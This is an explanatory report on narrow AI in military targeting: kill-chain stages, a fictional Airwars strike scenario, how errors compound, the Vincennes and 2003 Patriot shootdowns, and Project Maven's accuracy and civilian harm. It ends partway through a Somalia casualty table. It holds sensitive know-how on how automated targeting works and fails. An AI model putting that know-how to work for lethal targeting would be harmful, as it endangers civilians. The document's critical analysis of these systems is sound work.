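# Military systems built from narrow AI: targeting, drones and air combat without a general agent

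## Narrow AI and the steps of an attack

Narrow AI is software built for one kind of task, which cannot set itself other tasks. Armed forces use it to pick out vehicles in drone video, score people as suspected fighters, steer a drone through the last seconds of its flight and manoeuvre a fighter jet. Joined together, these programs influence whom an army attacks, how soon and how often. Much of this technology is old. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) recounts that decision-support software dates from the 1970s and that weapons that select their own targets within tight limits have existed for decades. More recently, developers have trained the software on large collections of examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and it can now process untidy material such as video, speech and phone records.

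Narrow AI is also limited by its training. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building machines that match people at everything, Aguirre (2025) points out that developers must retrain such a system for each new task. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind ChatGPT, can attempt many kinds of task on instruction. A general agent would go further. Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence as high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, and observes that existing systems fall short on at least one of these. A homing missile has some autonomy but almost no generality. The distinction between narrow and general is less clear when an army gives a general-purpose model one fixed job, such as translating intercepted messages. In that job the model is one more component, though it still tends to produce fluent text that is false.

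"Superhuman" also needs care, because its military meaning is narrower. One widely used scale, which *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarises, rates a system by the share of people it outperforms at a given task: competent above 50%, expert above 90%, virtuoso above 99%, and superhuman if it beats everyone. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is superhuman at Go but not even competent at anything else. For this reason, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) excludes AlphaGo from its definition of superintelligence, which requires superiority across virtually all tasks. In military use, "superhuman" means better than people on one measure, such as aim, speed or volume. Ukraine's defence ministry credits its Avengers software with analysing more than 100,000 video streams a month and identifying 70% of enemy equipment in real time. Few headquarters could find the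 staff to watch that much video, though a person watching a single stream closely might well spot more than 70% of the equipment.

Military staffs divide an attack into steps and call the sequence the kill chain. The version in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* has six:

- find: detect an enemy object
- fix: establish its exact coordinates and confirm its status
- track: follow its movement
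- target: choose the means of attack
- engage: use the weapon
- assess: study the result and decide whether to strike again

If one step fails, the attack stops. The sensor-to-shooter time, from detection by a sensor to the use of a weapon, matters because the enemy can use it to move or hide. According to the ministry, 15 to 20 minutes or more could pass between an observer's sighting and the first shot when soldiers coordinated fire by hand. The ministry presents AI as a way to shorten every step without replacing any, and says that automatic analysis of imagery can save analysts up to 90% of their time at the detection stage. Both figures come from a government that uses and promotes the technology.

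### An invented attack

A more critical account comes from Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, and the AI Now Institute, a research body critical of the AI industry. In July 2026 they published Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an illustrated story about a fictional strike. The AI Now Institute openly presented the project as showing how militaries are "offloading life and death decisions to flawed technologies". The story also divides an attack into six stages (sensor and data, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, assessment), but its emphasis differs from the ministry's, with three stages coming before anyone selects a target. This suits a story about a person, because software has to infer from indirect signs whether a man out of uniform belongs to an army, while a tank is recognisable by its appearance.

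In the story, two neighbouring countries are at war, and one army is watching a town from which the other side has launched attacks. At the sensor and data stage, software scans satellite images for unusual changes. Within a month it flags twelve sites, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Such software includes convolutional neural networks, which learn visual patterns, and autoencoders, which learn what normal data look like and so can detect departures from it. These programs typically err by mistaking ordinary variation for a threat; the trucks might, for example, be supplying a food bank.

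The army then begins surveillance by drawing a virtual fence around the building and logging every phone that crosses it. One of the phones sends a text message, a large language model translates it, and the words "launching soon" trigger an emergency procedure. Language models are prone to mistakes with dialect and context, but the analyst on shift cannot read the dialect and the duty translator is unavailable.

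For intelligence and identification, the system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. The army has already given every resident a score from 1 to 10 for their estimated likelihood of belonging to the opposing army, and it treats anyone with a seven or above as a member. Christo has a seven. The score is based on some social media posts, six calls to soldiers in two weeks, a Facebook contact list that is about 30% soldiers, and three journeys near a base recorded by hacked street cameras. The models are decision trees, which sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions, and random forests, which combine the answers of many such trees. They often classify civilians as combatants. The analyst has three minutes, skips part of the evidence and confirms the score. According to journalists, the Israeli system Lavender also scores people.

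In the selection step, a drone arrives over the building. Its computer vision, again a convolutional network, detects trucks, labels what four people are loading as crates, and classes the four as military-aged males by their size and gait. The analyst urgently recommends a strike before the convoy leaves. Convolutional networks are less reliable when the setting or light differs from that in their training images. Even a correct label would be weak evidence that the four are combatants, since most military-aged men in most towns are civilians.

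If the commander agrees, the strike can go ahead without AI, but the weapon may use AI for terminal guidance, which steers the last part of the flight. Wood and colleagues describe two uses: the weapon makes the final choice of target within limits set by its operators, or software takes over only if jamming cuts the operator's link. The typical error is locking on to the wrong object. Wood and colleagues cite the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, as an example of thin training. Its software learned from more than 800,000 image frames, which they calculate would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film. Running time is a crude measure, because varied stills can be more useful for training than days of similar footage, but it is fair to ask what the images covered.

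The last step is assessment. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lists damage assessment among the jobs that AI can support. Computer vision can compare images from before and after the strike. The images will show burnt trucks but not who was driving them, so the army can still record the strike as a success even if it was wrong about Christo.

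### Who decides

Until the strike, the software in the story is a decision-support system, which gathers data and recommends actions that a person accepts or rejects. The American Maven Smart System is one example. An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. It doesn't have to contain AI, and some definitions include landmines. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the practical difference is how a mistake leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

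A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack, and a human on the loop if a person watches and can stop it. One machine may allow both, as with the Patriot air defence missile, which has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from cases like this that a system's category can depend as much on how an army configures and commands it as on its hardware.

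Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the distinction is fairly superficial in practice. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an interview from 2026, she argued that people under the pressure of war simply approve what the software recommends. The same broadcast included a statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Both claims can be true, since a person can have the final decision and still approve whatever the software recommends. The value of human review depends on whether reviewers have the time, evidence and standing to refuse.

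How long an army can spend reviewing each target depends partly on how many analysts it employs. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (August 2026), a paper by Tollast, Sylvia and Savill published by the British defence institute RUSI, mentions a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take 150 hours of work, or nineteen analysts on eight-hour shifts. At an hour each, it would take 375 analysts.

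Reviewers may tend to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias, or to reject it even when it is right, which is called algorithm aversion. The error that matters most for civilians is the false positive, a person or object that the software wrongly marks as a target. The number of false positives depends on how rare real targets are as well as on how good the software is. In a town of 9,800 civilians and 200 enemy soldiers, a scoring system that classifies 95% of each group correctly would flag 190 soldiers and 490 civilians, so civilians would make up 72% of the list.

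### How errors add up

Khlaaf's main technical complaint is that the programs in a kill chain feed into one another, each with its own flaws. The simplest way to put a number on this is to assume six steps, each right 95% of the time, where success or failure at one step has no effect on the others. The chance that all six are right is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735

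or 73.5%. Roughly one run in four contains at least one error, although every component looks good on its own. For the whole chain to be right 95% of the time, each step would have to reach about 99.15%.

In a real chain, errors at one step carry over into later ones. If each step is 95% accurate when its input is sound, the whole chain is still correct 73.5% of the time, but the other runs turn out worse than that calculation suggests, because one early mistake leads to more. In the Airwars story, the unverified translation triggers the emergency procedure, which leaves the analyst only three minutes. A mistake at the second stage would therefore weaken the check at the third. Several signs can also have a single cause, in which case they confirm less than they appear to. A man whose brothers are soldiers will phone soldiers, have them among his contacts and perhaps drive past their base,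 whether or not he has joined up himself, but the software counts these as three separate signs.

Other differences make the chain safer. Many errors end an attack instead of misdirecting it. If the satellite software overlooks the trucks, for example, nobody goes on to look for Christo. So the 26.5% of runs with an error would not all end in wrongful strikes. People also catch mistakes. Khlaaf cited an Associated Press investigation into Israel's use of language models, in which a model confused an Arabic word for "payment" with "payload" and people ended up on a target list before someone noticed. A reviewer who stopped nine in ten faulty runs would cut them from 26.5 per hundred to fewer than three, while one who stopped one in ten would leave about 24.

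Published accuracy figures rarely fit this formula. Khlaaf put the baseline accuracy of such systems at 30 to 60% without specifying the systems or the type of error. If each of the six steps were 60% accurate, all six would be right less than 5% of the time, but translation and detection scores measure different things and can't sensibly be multiplied. The Ukrainian ministry's 70% is the share of real equipment that the software finds, and does not measure how many tractors it marks as tanks.

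### Four sources of harm

Military AI can do damage in ways other than misidentification. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on far more general systems, classifies AI risks by their causes. With some adjustment, the same categories apply to narrow systems.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Shah and colleagues define it as the system "knowingly" causing harm against the developer's intent, which is broader than it sounds because they also count learned biases. Still, no AI system in the Airwars story has a plan of its own. They define misuse as a user's deliberate use of a system for harm against the developer's wishes, which fits weapons badly because the developer of a weapon intends harm to someone. The military equivalent is use outside the law or the system's approved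 purpose, such as when a commander lowers the threshold for Christo's town from seven to five, knowing that the list will fill with civilians.

Shah and colleagues use the word "mistakes" for accidents in which a system causes harm that nobody intended and that it could not have recognised, as with a bad translation. They expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most of these. One of their remedies is to keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes, but an army that uses AI for targeting has already given that up.

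Structural risk arises from how technology changes rivals' incentives. No single fault or misuse causes it, so correcting one person or system would not prevent it. If each side shortens its kill chain because the other has, both may end up with three-minute reviews that neither would have chosen alone. The four sources overlap, as the paper acknowledges. In this example, rivalry leads to the three-minute review, which is too short to prevent the accident.

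Wood and colleagues would object to much of this vocabulary. They argue that "military AI" lumps together systems with so little in common that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. Face recognition raises the question of bias by appearance. Software that transcribes intercepted radio traffic hardly raises that question, but it may get a regional idiom wrong. A weapon with last-second guidance raises mainly questions of reliability. A program that predicts when aircraft need maintenance may have no data from the aircraft that failed worst. Rules for "AI" in general would suit few of these systems, so they want critics and regulators to name the system and its use.

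That is sound advice for examining a component, and it is why each stage of the invented attack had its own model and its own error. It works less well for the connections between components. The survey deliberately leaves out most questions about how armies deploy the systems, but it does include platforms that combine several models. MetaConstellation, from the American software company Palantir, merges satellite images, radar, text and other data, and can issue alerts based on rules its users define. Testing each model separately would not reveal what such a platform shows its operator when one of them is wrong.

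## Automated air defence and its accidents, 1988–2003

Well before armed forces used machine learning, people died because air defence crews acted quickly on wrong information. The best-documented cases involve two American systems. Aegis links a warship's radar, computers, displays and missiles, and Patriot does a similar job on land for the US Army. Both followed rules that engineers had written by hand. In 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner even though their computer's data fitted an airliner. In 2003 Patriot crews in the Iraq war shot down two friendly jets after their computers reported incoming missiles.

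### Why missile defence came first

An incoming missile leaves its target very little time to respond. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1988, wanted Aegis ships in the Persian Gulf because of the Silkworm, an anti-ship missile that Iran could launch at a few minutes' notice and that would arrive within seconds. If a crew needs a minute for each decision and twenty missiles arrive within two minutes, eighteen will get through before anyone has considered them. Air defence is also easier to write down as rules than most military tasks, because radar measures speed, height and course, and a ballistic missile moves quite differently from an aircraft. A mistaken shot wastes only an interceptor if nothing else is in the sky.

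That condition held for Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes Safeguard in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Once someone authorised Safeguard to start, its computer ran most of the battle, which was reasonable for a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot's designers adapted their automatic mode from Safeguard's logic, but Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where the sky is crowded and radar tracks are often ambiguous.

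Patriot's semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop, while its automatic mode leaves one only on the loop. In both modes the operator can abort the missile in flight. Hawley mainly criticises automatic mode for being nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which a crew can influence an engagement already under way. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles came too fast for semi-automatic operation. According to Hawley, the Army came out of the war overconfident about automatic mode, and then reduced its crews' training and experience.

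Aegis has a similar range of settings, from manual to automatic. In manual operation, people make and carry out each decision. In the intermediate settings, the computer prepares the engagement and a person fires. In automatic operation, the computer fires at anything that meets conditions the crew entered in advance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Aegis, Patriot and the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun for a ship's last defence, among weapons that can operate autonomously under defined conditions. A single ship can mix these settings. On the day the airliner was destroyed, the cruiser USS Vincennes had one Phalanx in automatic mode under a "hold fire" order, but to launch a long-range missile, a coordinator had to give an order, a supervisor had to press a button and the captain had to turn a key.

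### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. An Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, USS Stark, by mistake the year before, and the Navy had since told its captains they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. Intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from there and flew towards the ship.

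Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry and reported its findings in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team could compare the ship's data tapes, minute by minute, with what the crew said and did.

| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded height (feet) | On board Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
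| 10:17 | 47 | just after take-off | An operator labels the contact "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire; radio warnings go unanswered |
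| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | Soon afterwards, a coordinator reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | The ship launches two missiles |

The Airbus was at 13,500 feet, still climbing and inside its assigned airway, when the missiles hit it and killed all 290 people on board. Radar had first detected the plane about seven minutes earlier. Captain Will Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, but was occupied for most of that time with the gunboats and a jammed gun. General George Crist, who headed US forces in the region, thought Rogers had less than a minute to make the actual decision.

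The F-14 report came from identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query and reads the code that an aircraft returns. All aircraft can answer in Mode III, but only military ones use Mode II. The Airbus sent a Mode III code throughout. But the identification supervisor was using a separate indicator whose search area did not follow the aircraft on his screen. He left it pointing at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, and it probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground there, which the weather that day carried unusually far. The ship's main system never recorded a Mode II reply for Flight 655.

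The error about height is harder to explain. The coordinator who called out the descent had a console that showed the aircraft climbing. The captain's air defence adviser also had a console showing this, but passed the report on without looking at it. He later testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable rather than to data. The large screens that the captain relied on could not show height. A Navy psychiatrist and physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment": once the coordinator was sure he was tracking an F-14, his mind may have distorted information that did not fit. Several of the crew remembered a height of 7,800 feet. Fogarty found that the airliner passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

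The crew's version also became the first official account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe at first described a plane diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal corridor.

The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from USS Vincennes, had much the same information about Iran Air Flight 655 but judged it no threat because of its course, its lack of radar emissions and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Two of his crew took it for a pilgrim flight. However, the aircraft was not flying straight at Sides, and Captain Rogers of Vincennes had some grounds for suspicion. The flight was 27 minutes late, so it did not match the timetable his crew had checked. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two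 were commercial. The pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency, and the warnings from Vincennes did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

Aegis had correct data that fitted an airliner, namely a steady climb, a Mode III code and a position within the airway. These were not proof, because Iranian military aircraft had used the same codes and airways. The crew disregarded this data, but the system had not identified the aircraft as an airliner. Its radar could not tell a large aircraft from a small one, and Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Some later writers credit it with more. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of how West Point cadets use AI advice, says that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output.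 The Department of Defense report does not support that.

It is uncertain whether correct data would have saved the flight. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone, and Crist thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 report, the contact would still have been an "assumed hostile" that was approaching the ship and ignoring warnings, and that it could have attacked from its true height. Crowe had an interest in defending the Navy, and he blamed Iran above all. Still, his argument shows that even if the crew had read their screens correctly, the procedure would have treated an unknown aircraft as an enemy until proven otherwise, with almost no time to find that proof.

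The US military was also investigating itself, and it had neither the wreckage nor the flight recorder. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from an American archive of diplomats' memories, places the cruiser in Iranian territorial waters, although the cruiser's radio warnings had said international waters. The tape data deserve more confidence than the excuses, because the data contradict the Navy's own crew. Nobody was disciplined. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci promised psychological testing for operators and changes to the Aegis displays.

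### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but a battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005), a review by the Pentagon's outside advisers, counts nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, eight of them successful and the ninth probably so. In the other two of the 11 engagements, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery they mistook for an enemy one. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* adds that the battery had mistakenly been tracking the aircraft.

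On the night of 22 March, the Tornado was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait when its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad, because the programmers had based them on the many such missiles in use worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's IFF did not respond, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) also reports that the battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode. Its communications equipment was still on its way from America, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

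The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had taught them little about recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The ministry lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but it uses the term to mean that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, and it says the crew launched the missile. Hawley attributes the loss more broadly to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* judges that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the loss, although other systems might have prevented it had they worked. On any of these accounts, a person with one minute to decide, no second source of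 information and orders to trust the computer adds little protection.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the computer could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Hawley explains that the officer either did not know or did not remember that the batteries under him were in automatic mode. His order therefore allowed the computer to fire, and the first available launcher did. As the interceptor neared the missile's expected position, it switched on its own seeker and found an F/A-18. The Register (2004) names the pilot who died as Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy.

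An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile. Hawley considered that unfair. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft.

### What the investigators recommended

The Defense Science Board found three weaknesses: IFF that had already performed badly in many exercises, poor links between air defence systems, and an operating method designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq there were only nine missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. A system that misread one sortie in a thousand as a missile would produce 41 false targets, more than four for each real one. Patriot did far better than that, but the board estimated that, with about 60 batteries watching so many flights, there were millions of chances for a mistake. It recommended giving operators more oversight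 and control.

Hawley agrees with most of this diagnosis but doubts the remedy. Supervising a largely automatic system means watching for hours while nothing happens, then understanding an unusual situation within seconds, and people do this badly. He thinks an inadequately trained crew makes the system fully automatic in practice, and after decades of working with Patriot he was no longer sure what training would be adequate. He had warned the Army about these problems in a paper written in 1992, so he has a stake in being right, but he also reports that similar errors still occurred in later tests, mainly when events did not follow the test script.

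*Machine Failing* (2024) uses Vincennes and the 2003 incidents to argue that military accidents often begin in how armed forces buy and develop software. In an earlier Patriot failure, the system lost precision after running too long without a restart. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, but they gave the correction low priority because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer on that long. The argument also fits Vincennes, where the captain's screens did not show aircraft altitude and the IFF indicator did not follow its target.

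*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) presents Patriot as a case of people following wrong automation and Aegis as a case of bias against automation, and attributes the difference to how the Army and the Navy train and organise their crews. The contrast is sound, except that the Vincennes crew also started from a misleading machine reading and then held to it despite better data. No general instruction about trust would have prevented both disasters, because more trust in the computer might have saved Flight 655, while the Tornado's crew died because a Patriot crew trusted theirs. The Vincennes crew would have corrected their height error by looking at a console, but the Patriot crews had few independent facts to check.

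Removing the automation is also risky. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a high level of automation is necessary against a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive together. Operators who insist on approving each shot, or who distrust the computer too much, could be overwhelmed. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to obtain permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. The order was never tested, because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

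## Project Maven and computer vision in drone footage, 2017–2020

Nobody has managed to write rules like Patriot's for drone video, because a lorry looks different from every angle and in every light. American forces therefore relied on people to watch the video, but their drones filmed far more than those people could watch. In Bateman and Manson's podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson describes five people who stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. Some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to CSIS's explainer *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Project Maven, thought the budget ruled out hiring another 1,000 analysts, as Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* reports.

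Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, approved Project Maven in April 2017. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran it until late 2021. Most of what the public knows about its early years comes from Manson's 2026 book on the project, which Kraus (2026) reviewed for the legal site Lawfare in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. Before Work approved the project, a colleague of Cukor's had paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The demonstration put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Work was impressed and wanted AI in the field by the end of the year.

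### How a detector works

To train a detector, people go through video frame by frame, draw a box around each object of interest and label it "vehicle", "person" or "building". The software predicts the boxes and labels for the same frames, measures how far its predictions are from the human ones, and adjusts its internal settings to reduce the difference. It repeats this many thousands of times. One Maven algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book.

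The detector draws boxes around objects in new video and gives each box a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Users set a threshold, and the software hides every box that scores below it. Raising the threshold hides more false positives but also more real targets.

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) studied how people check image labels. In 1,797 trials, a standard image network labelled a photograph correctly 891 times and wrongly 906 times, so wrong labels were unusually common.

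| Threshold | Correct labels shown | Correct labels hidden | Wrong labels shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 836 | 55 | 418 |
| 0.90 | 581 | 310 | 71 |
| 0.95 | 478 | 413 | 27 |

Suppose every correct label marked a real vehicle and every wrong one marked a rock. At a threshold of 0.50, the operator would see 94% of the vehicles, but a third of the boxes would contain rocks. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would remove most of the rocks but also hide 310 vehicles. At 0.95, the operator would miss nearly half of the vehicles, and 27 rocks would still be on the screen.

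The right threshold depends on how the detections will be used. A low threshold makes sense when an analyst only has to glance at each box, provided there aren't too many boxes to check. False positives matter much more if someone may fire at what is in the box. The score is also easy to misread. A score of 0.95 for "vehicle" means that the image closely resembles the vehicles in the training footage, but it doesn't indicate who is driving.

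Detectors also confuse things that look alike from above. In *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020), researchers trained a detector to find excavators, and many of its false positives were ground graders, another kind of construction machine. When they retrained it with graders as a separate category, the share of its detections that were correct rose from 81% to 91%. This fix works only for look-alikes that developers have thought of and have pictures of.

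### First deployments

Maven met Work's deadline. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, follows Manson in dating Maven's arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. In the Middle East it processed video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. In Somalia it went to Baledogle Airbase, used by American special forces fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group. Maven's developers had first trained their models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who managed Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. Manson writes that the operational risks of a mistake were lower there, presumably meaning the risks to the Americans.

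The special forces found the software useless and disconnected it. It labeled clouds as flying school buses, and the following year in Afghanistan it labeled trees as people and rocks as buildings. With a contractor's help, the operators in Somalia later found it useful for spotting people and vehicles. During one raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even then, according to Kraus, more than half of its detections were wrong. By the end of 2018, Maven was in use at over 60 sites.

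### Google leaves and Palantir arrives

Google was one of Maven's early suppliers. When its employees found out in 2018, many protested, and the company decided not to renew its contract. It also published AI principles that included a promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, but it dropped that promise less than seven years later. Pentagon officials had presented Maven as an intelligence tool, far removed from targeting. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Manson's book shows that Maven's founders intended it from the start to speed up the kill chain, so the protesters' understanding of the project was more accurate than its public description.

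Their success was limited. Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and Maven kept using them afterwards with another company maintaining them. This arrangement ended only when Apple bought that company in early 2020.

Cukor had wanted Google to build a digital map of the battlefield on which a user could click a white dot to target whatever was there. After Google's decision, he took the idea to Palantir, whose data software he had helped introduce in Afghanistan in 2011. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to narrow down targets for air strikes in February 2024.

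### How accurate Maven was

Published accuracy figures for Maven range from under 10% to about 80%, partly because they measure different things. The highest dates from the first week of combat trials, when the trade publication Defense One reported that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Manson found that more than half of the detections in Somalia were wrong, but both findings could be true of the same detector. A detector that found 80 of 100 real vehicles and also marked 100 rocks as vehicles would have found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its detections would be wrong.

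The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts came later, from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven's main tester. Manson visited the corps in about 2023 for a magazine article, as she recounts in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The corps' analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, and Maven about 60%. Writers who repeat these figures often add that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in difficult conditions, but some say this happened in snow and others in desert. Snow is more plausible, because Maven's training footage came largely from deserts and its algorithms struggled with snow in Ukraine.

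The first generation of models scored below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a news site's summary of reporting that draws on Manson's book. According to the book, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan managed 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the models also had trouble with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Accuracy dropped wherever the view differed from the training footage, not just in one kind of weather. An army entering a new war will often have little footage of it to train on.

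Civilian research has measured the effect of snow under more controlled conditions. *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022) tested how well two networks found people in drone images, then added falling snow to similar images. The simpler network's accuracy fell from 73% to 58%, while the stronger one's fell only from 94% to 90%. This suggests that better models cope better with bad weather, though the tests used only a handful of volunteers, who were not trying to hide.

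Long after Maven reached Ukraine, it still produced ten false positives for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, analysts searching 100 square kilometres would have to dismiss 1,000 of them.

Maven's clearest advantage was speed. As American forces were about to launch a drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. This is the best evidence in these accounts that a detector could protect civilians, but it is a single case that the Maven team itself chose to test.

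### The Barisha strike

One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. They focused most of their surveillance on the compound. About 300 metres away, three men were driving through the village. Maven detected their vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters hit the vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, a 35-year-old father of five, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

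Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and his friends had finished a day's work at an olive press and that they were driving him home. The US military rejected his claim. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", which goes somewhat beyond what is known. The detection itself appears to have been correct, since there was a vehicle on the road. If the men were farm workers, the fatal mistake was to treat them as fighters, and a vehicle detector cannot make that distinction, however accurate it is. Yet the software probably did matter. It alerted the commander to a car that nobody had noticed, using the same ability that picked out the shepherd, during a raid in which any approaching vehicle might bring enemy reinforcements.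 The commander then had to make a decision with very little time to learn who was inside.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept tried to find out whether Maven had made American attacks in Somalia more or less dangerous for civilians overall. They compared the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after.

Airwars compiles its records from Somali and American news, US military statements, other investigators' work, official replies to its information requests and Somali posts on Twitter, as *Back Again* (2023), a study of the American air campaign, explains. It grades each report of civilian harm. A "fair" rating means that it found at least two credible sources, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*. Bot Mutiny gives the results, from which the deaths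 per 100 strikes follow:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
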